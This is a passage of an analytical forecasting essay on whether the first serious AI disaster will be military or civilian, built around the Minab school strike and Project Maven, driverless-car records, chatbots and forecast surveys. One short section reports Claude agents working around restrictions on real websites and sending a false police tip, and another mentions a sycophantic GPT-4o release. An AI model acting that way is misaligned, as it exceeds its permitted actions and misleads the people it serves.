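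In Belgrade, the planners meant to hit a different building and got its location wrong, whereas in Minab the planners had the right location for the building on their list but did not know what it had become. Events then unfolded in much the same way because, in both cases, a protected building was missing from the databases, what somebody knew did not reach the people who needed it, and later reviewers relied on the same faulty information.

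The Belgrade bombing is good evidence against assuming that a slower process run by people would have spared the school. Its target was the only one the CIA nominated in the whole campaign, so the agency was hardly rushing through a long list. But one case is not enough to tell whether such errors are rarer without AI. Software that lets an air force attack more targets in the first days also leaves less time to check the remaining targets after the first mistake.

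### Applying the tests

The Minab strike easily passes the threshold of 50 deaths, but not the thresholds of 1,000 or more that some forecasting questions use. It was also almost certainly a false engagement. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets had not known the building was a school. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the building was the intended point of impact, and rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. Both accounts can be true if the crew hit the building it was aiming at, but planners would have left it alone had they known who was inside.

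The mission went further, calling the failure "beyond mere negligence" and finding that the United States had acted recklessly, in passages quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report: Reasonable Grounds to Believe US Committed War Crimes in Iran*. Just Security had earlier argued that the known facts fell short of a war crime, because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. This disagreement matters less for the forecast than for the people responsible, because the strike was a mistake about the target whether or not it was reckless.

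It is less certain whether the software counts as AI, because Maven combines models that learned from data with ordinary programs that look up records. If a model ranked the compound above other targets, or a language model summarised its file and left out a warning, then a learned model produced the harmful output. But an ordinary search may have returned the compound because MIDB listed it, in which case no learned model was responsible for that output. The published accounts are too vague to establish which happened. The Decoder attributes the 1,000 suggestions to Claude inside Maven, while Albergotti describes Claude mainly as scanning and summarising documents.

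The counterfactual test is the hardest. Human staff doing Maven's work could easily have attacked the school too. They would have used the same database, and the compound held a naval base, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, that any planner would have wanted to hit early.

Planners without Maven might not have attacked the building that morning, though. Iran closed its schools at 10:15, within minutes of the strike. If the planners had struck a day later, they would probably have destroyed an empty building. Maven could therefore have been a necessary cause of the deaths even if the building was going to be hit anyway.

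Write *r* for the chance that human staff would have kept the building on the target list, and *t* for the chance that they would then have struck it while it was full. If Maven recommended the building, the chance that its recommendation was a necessary cause is

1 − *r* × *t*.

If *r* is 90% and *t* is 70%, then without Maven the school would still have had a 63% chance of being hit while full. That leaves a 37% chance that Maven was a necessary cause, or about 30% for someone who is only 80% sure that Maven made the recommendation. Both *r* and *t* are guesses, though one reason to set *t* high is that planners spend the longest preparing the targets for the first morning of a war.

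Bloomberg's list of several failures does not settle this. The outdated record was surely a necessary cause. Overreliance on AI could be another, if officers who trusted the software less would have checked again. But "contributed" can also describe something that made a bad process slightly worse without changing its result.

Nothing published so far suggests that Maven malfunctioned. It appears to have processed a false record as its makers intended. The working definition doesn't require a malfunction, but the Metaculus malfunction questions do. Those questions might also exclude the Minab strike as a case of negligence if officials did ignore warnings.

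| What the definition requires | Does Minab count? |
|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths, with AI contributing in any way | Yes, if Bloomberg's account is right |
| At least 50 deaths, with a learned model's output as a necessary cause (the working definition) | Undecided |
| AI as the main cause | Probably not, given the old record and the ignored warnings |
| No human approval of the target | Almost certainly not |
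| An AI malfunction | No, on present evidence |
| At least 1,000 deaths | No |

Under the loosest of these definitions, a serious military AI disaster has probably already happened. Minab may not have been the first, because Lavender's errors in Gaza could have met that definition earlier. Minab is also a strong candidate under the working definition, but nobody can yet confirm that it qualifies. Forecasters who write new questions about the first serious AI disaster should therefore state whether Minab counts.

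### The official reaction and the missing report

An American official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. But President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it. Four days later, the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded that the findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not a "blameless mistake". More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth that month to ask about AI's part in the campaign.

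In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But about four months after the strike, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

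Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. When the mission published its findings in September, the White House and the State Department rejected them. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its own report until after the November midterm elections. As of early December, there was still no word of its release. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike and gave details in less than a month.

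These events suggest that armed forces can't pass off every large error as ordinary casualties of war. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths within a day, and outsiders identified the missile from video and fragments soon afterwards. But the Minab strike was easier to expose than many others, because the victims were plainly civilians, only the United States was known to be using that weapon in the war, and Iran's government wanted to publicize the strike. A strike on adults in a remote place, by a force that shares its weapons with others, would get much less attention.

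Nine months after the strike, outsiders know roughly how many people died, but they still don't know what part AI played, including what Maven displayed and who acted on it. Many people blamed AI before there was evidence about its role, which risked overstating that role. AI incident databases now list the strike, but a listing shows only that somebody reported AI's involvement, not that anyone proved it was a necessary cause.

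The Pentagon's report could settle much of this if it included Maven's logs. The logs should show which part of the software produced the recommendation, whether a warning about the age of the record appeared beside it, and how long the last reviewer spent on the target. Old war plans would be even more useful. If planners had assigned a missile to that building for the first morning of a war before they began using Maven, the software was probably not a necessary cause of the strike. If the building was added to the first day's list only after Maven ranked it, there would be a strong case that the software was necessary.

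But if investigators looked only for broken rules, the Pentagon could publish a report that covers blame thoroughly without settling the counterfactual test.

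## Comparing the civilian record

Nobody has yet shown that a civilian machine-learning system killed 50 people in one event. Civilian AI could still cause the first confirmed disaster, because people use it far more often than armed forces use theirs, and because investigators can often find out what the software did. Both factors vary a lot between sectors, and cars have the best records.

### Cars that assist their drivers

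Driver assistance software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road. Tesla sells two well-known versions, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, estimates in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that about 2.88 million Teslas have had FSD. By October 2025, public tallies had linked 65 deaths to Autopilot.

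NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes, 29 of them fatal, in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was on. A tally of this kind includes crashes that Autopilot did not cause.

| What NHTSA found | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla drove into something in its path | 13 |
| A test version of FSD was involved | 1 |
| Too little information to decide | 4 |
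| Another vehicle was at fault | 4 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully on | 7 |

The 13 crashes in the first row killed 14 people. NHTSA could measure how much time the driver had to react in 109 similar crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency concluded that Tesla let drivers use its software very freely and only weakly checked whether they were paying attention. Automation bias evidently occurs outside combat too.

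Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023 to fix this. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the fix was good enough, listing 20 crashes.

Few assisted-driving crashes kill more than one or two people. One of the worst killed three university students in China in March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete divider. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the car had been travelling at 116 kilometres per hour with its assistance system on. A car holds about five people, so *k*, the chance that an error reaches 50 people at once, is close to zero unless the car hits a crowd or a bus.

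Investigators can reconstruct these crashes in detail. The NTSB (2026), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. In the last five seconds before one of them, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds, yet the car's monitoring system still rated him as attentive. The BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash, and federal rules do not require it to. Other recorders in the car supplied much of the missing data, whereas nobody outside the Pentagon has comparable data for Minab.

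Absorption is clearly a civilian problem too, as some deaths are still recorded as ordinary accidents. Tesla blacks out the descriptions in nearly all the crash reports it files with the government. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matches the remaining details to local news. By mid-October 2026, it had identified nine fatal crashes in which Tesla had reported that driver assistance was on, but the original public accounts had not mentioned it. In Moraine, Ohio, where a motorcyclist died, news outlets had not even identified the car as a Tesla. The software may not have caused all nine crashes. Senator Markey's office says Tesla has also reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes.

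### Cars without drivers

Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. It says its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about three, where human drivers would have had 58).

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers', while Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both could be right, since the two comparisons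 cover different years and kinds of crash.

Waymo has not yet driven far enough for its record on deaths alone to prove that it is much safer than human drivers. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and says that the records do not establish that Waymo caused any of the deaths. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that in the first crash, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. If Waymo's software caused no deaths in 271 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with an average of roughly 1.2 for American drivers as a whole.

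Another limit analysts have raised is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human figures in Waymo's comparison also exclude freeways, where its cars had trouble in 2026. In June, the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars and paused freeway trips after cars entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026). It updated the software and resumed freeway trips.

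Between 1 October and 6 November there were eight more incidents involving closed lanes, and another three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It later recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, once over the closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the June update had not solved the problem, which was present in every car in the fleet.

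Whole fleets can also stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. In March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan stopped at the same time, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino 2026, Fortune).

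A frozen car is much less dangerous than one that fails at speed. A fault in Waymo's fleet would have to kill one person for every 90 cars to cause 50 deaths. Among Teslas with FSD, one death for every 57,700 cars would be enough. Tesla's drivers are supposed to be watching, which lowers the risk, but the crash reviews give little reason to rely on that. A bad update to millions of ordinary cars is therefore a bigger danger than a fault in driverless taxis, which are still few and easy to call back.

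### Chatbots and medical software

Chatbots have far more users than any car. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people a week.

Families have sued over some of the deaths that followed such conversations. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Most of these cases concern a single death. The counterfactual question is also hardest here, because a court has to decide whether someone already in distress would have lived without the chatbot.

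Fifty such deaths would count as one disaster only if they had a common cause, which a bad update could provide. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses. If a similar version led to the death of one in 20,000 of those 1.2 million people in a week, the 60 deaths would be a serious AI disaster under the working definition. But about 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide every week, so the total would rise by only 0.4%, too little for anyone to notice in the statistics. Families and lawyers would find some of the cases one by one, probably years later.

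Medical software has a similar problem. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a tool from Epic, used at hundreds of hospitals, that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one Michigan hospital system, it missed 67% of 2,552 cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. But a missed alert leaves a patient with the care they would have had without the tool, unless staff had come to assume that no alert meant no sepsis. The study did not count deaths, and any that occurred would have been scattered across many wards.

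### Cyberattacks, software flaws and stray agents

In July 2025, about 50 experts met to discuss AI and cybersecurity. Most agreed that attackers were adopting AI only gradually because phishing and stolen passwords still worked well, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). That judgment was soon out of date, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

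The thefts have grown too. In October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, or about 6% of the $100 billion threshold, partly by hijacking one of the company's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (November 2026) that the other steps needed no AI, so it is unclear how much the thieves would have stolen without the tool.

AI also helps find flaws before criminals do. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* reports that researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks. A flaw in such widely used software could do enormous damage in a day. However, people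 had written the faulty code, and AI made it faster to fix or exploit.

The closest precedent for a cyber disaster on the scale of the $100 billion threshold is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread to shipping firms, drug makers and other companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. Classifying cases by use makes NotPetya a military event, even though most of its victims were civilian companies. It did not use AI, but a future version that used AI to choose its own targets could easily be the first AI disaster to pass $100 billion, and it would also count as military.

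AI agents, which act on computer systems with little supervision, have done less harm so far. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police filter marked it as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Once it knew, the company quickly cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but the delay before that is more worrying, since an agent with access to a water plant's controls could do serious harm in much less than two months.

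### Markets and shared infrastructure

Thomas (2026), in *Where will AI strike first?*, says that many people who fear AI expect the first disaster to be a market crash. In this scenario, trading systems trained on the same data misread an ambiguous headline and all sell at once, and people then start selling too. Thomas says that such systems already move most of the money on major exchanges but gives no figures.

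The nearest example is the flash crash of May 2010, when close to $1 trillion in American share value disappeared and mostly came back within the hour. It seems better to count only lasting losses, although the crash would have been almost ten times the $100 billion threshold if temporary falls in price counted as damage. One of the worst single failures by lasting losses was at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, where old code left on a server lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss nearly destroyed the firm but was less than 0.5% of the threshold.

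A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike is better evidence that one mistake can cause damage in many places. In July 2024, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion. The fault was in an ordinary configuration file, but a bad AI model could spread through the same channels just as fast.

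### Why a civilian disaster could come first

People use civilian AI far more often than military AI, which initially seems like a very strong reason to expect civilian AI to cause serious harm sooner. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, while Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If each use were a separate chance of disaster, a target suggestion would have to be 2.5 million times as dangerous as a message for the two daily risks to be equal.

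But a strike on a single approved target can kill 50 people, which a single chatbot message can almost never do. Chatbots reach that threshold only if many conversations go wrong for the same reason, so the number of new models and updates is a better measure of *n* than the number of messages. Companies may release hundreds of models and updates a year in total. That is still a lot of chances, and each release reaches a huge number of people, but the gap between civilian and military exposure is much smaller than it would be if every message counted.

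Weak testing before release makes each of those chances more dangerous. Aircraft and many medical devices need approval before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the NTSB has called for standard performance requirements and more oversight of partial automation. Developers can release most chatbots without a regulator's approval. The January 2026 strategy would bring the newest commercial models into the armed forces within 30 days of release, so some flaws that companies miss could appear in civilian and military use at almost the same time.

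Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into the argument. Anyone can use a public chatbot, including people who want to build a weapon or shut down a hospital, while armies control who uses their targeting software. If intended harm counted, the case that civilian AI will cause serious harm first would be much stronger, but the working definition excludes it in both domains. Harm beyond what the attacker intended would still count, for example if a criminal used an AI agent to lock a hospital's billing records and the agent also shut down its ventilators.

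### What keeps single events small

A fault's death toll is the number of people it kills per day multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops it. A fault that kills two people a day takes 25 days to kill 50. Civilian regulators and companies often act much faster than that.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. It restarted them on a small scale nine months later and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

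Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, stopped its driverless trips after a crash that killed nobody. On 2 October 2023, another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly because officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise halted driverless trips nationwide two days after that, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

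Besides regulators, these companies feared losing customers, investors and lawsuits. The experts at the 2025 cybersecurity meeting argued that liability has improved safety where it exists, but that it is often unclear who is liable when an AI system fails. Armies face much less of this pressure. Central Command expanded its use of AI after Minab, and families of people killed in American strikes can rarely sue. Armies also have a better excuse to keep using a targeting system, because they cannot easily switch it off in the middle of a war.

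Halting a system limits harm only if someone notices the fault and can stop the system in time. Waymo can withdraw its cars from every freeway, but a developer that has let people download a model cannot get the copies back. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent widespread computer crashes. Faults are also harder to notice when deaths are spread among patients or lonely chatbot users than when a car drags a woman down a street.

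### The 737 MAX and the parity test

The most important civilian precedent is MCAS, a program without machine learning that Boeing added to its 737 MAX airliner to push the nose down when it appeared too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading led it to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, MCAS responded to another false reading in the same way, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157.

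Both crashes pass the counterfactual test fairly clearly, because a faulty sensor alone would not have forced the nose down. The day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots saved the same plane from the same fault by switching off the motor that moved the tail, after advice from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Regulators had approved the aircraft, and the same program was on hundreds of others. After the first crash, regulators told pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying. American officials grounded them three days after the second crash, 135 days after the first. The crashes killed 346 people even though civil aviation has some of the strictest testing and strongest powers to halt of any civilian industry.

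People who warn about military AI often cite the Patriot batteries and the Aegis system on the *Vincennes*. If those count as early military AI, then MCAS must count as early civilian AI, because engineers wrote the rules for all three by hand. Applying the same standard to both domains changes which one caused serious harm first.

| What counts | Earliest of these cases to pass 50 deaths | Domain |
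|---|---|---|
| Hand-written software that played any part | *Vincennes*, 1988 (290 dead) | Military |
| Hand-written software whose output was a necessary cause | Lion Air, 2018 (189 dead) | Civilian |
| Only software that learned from data | None confirmed | Undecided |

The *Vincennes* doesn't count in the second row because Aegis gave accurate readings and the crew misread them. Patriot missiles killed three people, far too few to qualify. The 1994 crash of a China Airlines jet at Nagoya, Japan, would strengthen the civilian claim in that row, since 264 people died after the pilots struggled against the autopilot.

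Going back further can reverse the answer again. If any automatic steering counts, there is a military case from 1944, when the American submarine USS *Tang* fired a torpedo that circled back and sank it, killing 78 of the crew. Which domain caused serious harm first therefore depends on which automated systems are counted, and anyone who counts the Patriot but leaves out the 737 MAX has assumed the answer.

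Restricting the comparison to learned software removes all these cases, but the same standard should still apply to military and civilian systems. Lavender may qualify as a military disaster if one flaw links enough of its errors, and Tesla's Autopilot could qualify as a civilian one on the same basis. NHTSA has identified a shared flaw and linked it to 14 deaths up to August 2023. If that flaw caused most of the 65 deaths in the public tallies, and an earlier fix would have prevented the later ones, Autopilot could also have passed the threshold without anyone noticing. That seems less likely than for Lavender, which may have wrongly marked thousands of people, but a forecaster who accepts Lavender as a candidate cannot dismiss Autopilot just because its deaths were spread across many crashes.

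## Turning the evidence into a probability

Forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI disaster, and some have said how they expect it to happen. Using those estimates to calculate the chance that the first disaster will be military requires several assumptions.

### What forecasters expect

The most relevant survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's, because its thresholds match the working definition. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked respondents how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median AI expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying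 these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

The forecasters considered military systems a less likely cause than infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, but a more likely one than transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking is evidence against the forecast, but not strong evidence. It reflects how often forecasters expected each cause, which favors broad categories such as infrastructure over narrower ones. Some of the cyberattacks would also count as military if an armed force carried them out.

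It is unclear whether Minab would qualify under the survey's question. The panel treated AI-assisted military systems as a possible cause, so an officer's approval probably doesn't disqualify a strike. But the survey took place three months after Minab, and anyone who thought the strike had already settled the question should have answered close to 100%. Most of the panel therefore either thought Minab did not count or read the question as covering only later events. In June, published accounts mostly blamed human error. Bloomberg reported in September that overreliance on AI had contributed, so the same people might answer differently now.

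There is little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 70% to the experts' 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022, and found the two groups about equally accurate. The outcomes were all known by mid-2025, so the result is only weak evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting 2050.

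### What the other surveys measure

The MIT study of 272 experts seems to give much more alarming figures, but they cover catastrophes that might kill no one, such as a collapse of democratic norms. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* rates an event with 1 to 99 casualties below "severe", which is itself one level below "catastrophic". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

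The study's weapons category is a poor guide to the risk of military error. It falls under malicious use and combines cyberattacks, weapon development and other mass harm. MIT Sloan reports that experts gave this category a 12% chance of catastrophe even with cost-effective precautions. An officer who trusted a bad target recommendation would fit better under "overreliance and unsafe use", a separate category that also covers emotional dependence on chatbots. The experts also named national security as one of the sectors most vulnerable to harm from AI, but that rating doesn't measure how much harm the sector would cause.

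In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology. Most had worked in the US government. From a list of military risks, 62% put AI speeding up decisions beyond human command in their top three. That fits the evidence on officers who have seconds to review a target, but people can rank a risk highly without expecting it soon. Separately, 26% gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, a threshold 200,000 times as high as 50 deaths.

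The researchers recruited people through professional networks, which may have attracted those already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, supported the work. Even so, the respondents also saw dangers outside the military. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 57% expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in the near term, which would raise the risk to civilian networks as well.

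### Comparing the forecasts as yearly rates

Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly rates. If a forecaster gives probability *P* to an event within *T* years, and the rate is constant, the rate is

*r* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*.

A rate of 0.04 per year means one event every 25 years on average. The table applies this to the panel and to questions on the forecasting sites, counting from roughly when people made each forecast.

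| Forecast | Event | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion by the end of 2050 | 62% | 0.04 |
| Institute's superforecasters, mid-2026 | Same | 70% | 0.05 |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion by the end of 2030 | 71% | 0.24 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | 40% | 0.08 |
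| Manifold, February 2026 | AI blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 | 73% | 0.13 |

The third row comes from Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lives*, and the last from its *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* The Metaculus figures appeared beside dschwarz and will_aldred's question about an AI cyberattack before 2025. Forecasters had correctly given such an attack only a 1% chance.

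The rates for events costing $1 billion are about six times the experts' rate, probably in part because the experts' dollar threshold is 100 times higher. If so, people on these sites expect many expensive failures that kill fewer than 50 people, and most of those failures would be civilian.

The Metaculus question with the higher thresholds is harder to reconcile with the panel. Almost anything that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion would also meet the panel's thresholds, so the panel's probability should be at least as high. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave 40% before 2032, while the experts' answers imply about 16% by 2031. One group must be badly wrong, unless the two understood AI's part in a disaster very differently.

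Some of the markets are also too small to trust. Only six people had traded on the 1,000-death question. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Manifold traders once gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance to one killing at least 1,000. Those probabilities can't both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

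In May 2025, Metaculus (2025) opened a question on when a G20 country will first field lethal AI weapons that work without a human in the loop. The median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. This is not an estimate of when such weapons will hit the wrong target, and decision support software could cause a serious AI disaster years before they are fielded.

### Which disaster comes first

None of these forecasts gives separate rates for military and civilian disasters, so the rates in the next step are invented. Let *m* be the yearly rate of serious military AI disasters and *c* the civilian rate. Suppose both rates are constant and a disaster in one domain does not affect the other.

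The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−(*m* + *c*)*t*). The chance that the military one then happens in the next instant is *m* d*t*. Adding up over every possible moment gives the chance that the military disaster comes first:

∫₀^∞ *m* e^(−(*m* + *c*)*t*) d*t* = *m* / (*m* + *c*).

If *m* is 0.20 and *c* is 0.15, the probability that military AI causes serious harm first is 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%. These inputs are only illustrative, and their total is about nine times the experts' rate of 0.04. But the probability depends only on the ratio of *m* to *c*, so rates of 0.023 and 0.017, which add up to 0.04, also give about 57%.

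The total matters as soon as the forecast has a deadline. The chance that a military disaster comes first and happens within *T* years is

*m* / (*m* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *c*)*T*)).

The chance within five years is 47% with the invented rates and 10% with the smaller ones. A prediction that the first AI disaster will be military is therefore much more likely to be right than a prediction that it will be military and happen by 2031.

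The rates will not be constant. The institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. If faster progress also raised the rates of smaller military and civilian disasters by the same factor, both would come sooner and the 57% would not change. It would change if, for example, armies adopted targeting software faster than power companies adopted AI agents.

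The calculation also starts the clock today and assumes that neither disaster has happened yet. Minab makes that doubtful. Write *q* for the chance that a military disaster has already qualified, before any civilian one. The chance that the military disaster comes first is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *m* / (*m* + *c*).

Setting *q* at 30%, one of the illustrative figures for Maven's part in Minab, raises the answer from 57% to 70%. A more careful estimate would lower *q* because the recommendation may not have come from a learned model, and would also account for Lavender and Autopilot as earlier candidates.

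### Allowing for recognition

To estimate whether the first disaster people recognise as caused by AI will be military or civilian, we multiply each rate by the chance of recognition. If, again for illustration, that chance is 0.4 for military disasters and 0.9 for civilian ones, then counting only future disasters, the military rate becomes 0.08 and the civilian rate 0.135. The first recognised disaster is then military 37% of the time.

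The military disaster still happens first 57% of the time. So in at least one case in five, people would remember a civilian disaster as the first even though a military one came before it.

The chance of recognition depends heavily on how much proof people demand. By 13 March, two weeks after the strike on Minab, the OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to the strike. But an AI system wrote that text, and the OECD does not present entries in its incident monitor as its official view. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is more cautious, describing the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated.

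If a database entry counts as recognition, the chance that a strike as large and widely reported as Minab would be recognized could be above 0.9. That chance could be below 0.1 if recognition requires an official finding that the software was a necessary cause. The same standard should apply to the civilian rate, because newspaper claims are no stronger as evidence about chatbots than about missiles.

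The probability also depends on how long people take to recognise a military disaster. Suppose they recognise a civilian disaster immediately but a military one only after *L* years. To be recognised first, the military disaster must then happen at least *L* years before the civilian one, so its chance of being recognised first is multiplied by e^(−*c*′*L*), where *c*′ is the civilian rate after allowing for recognition. With the rates above, a two-year delay cuts that chance from 37% to 28%. Outsiders took more than six years to learn of Maven's role at Barisha.

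### Which input matters most

The calculation is easier to examine as odds. The odds that the first recognised disaster is military are

(*m* / *c*) × (military recognition chance / civilian recognition chance).

Doubling the military rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the military recognition chance or halving the civilian rate. How much each input matters depends on how uncertain it is. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their illustrative values. The probability is 37% when all the inputs have those values.

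| Input | Range | Chance that the first recognised disaster is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military rate, *m* | 0.10 to 0.40 | 23% to 54% |
| Civilian rate, *c* | 0.075 to 0.30 | 54% to 23% |
| Military recognition chance | 0.08 to 0.80 | 11% to 54% |
| Civilian recognition chance | 0.60 to 1.00 | 47% to 35% |

The military recognition chance has the largest effect over these ranges. Its lower end is the 8% from the earlier illustration, in which outsiders establish 80% of large death tolls but rarely identify AI's role in them. Its upper end assumes that they identify AI's role whenever they establish the toll, which would probably require armed forces to publish their software's logs.

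A reader who thinks *m* could be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.0 can widen that row, which would make *m* matter more. But much of the doubt about the two rates is about how quickly AI will spread and how reliable it will be in general, which moves both rates in the same direction and largely cancels out. Doubt about military secrecy doesn't cancel, because it affects only the military side. A reader who wants to know which disaster will happen first, whether or not people notice it, can ignore the chances of recognition and use only the ratio of *m* to *c*.

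### Where such forecasts go wrong

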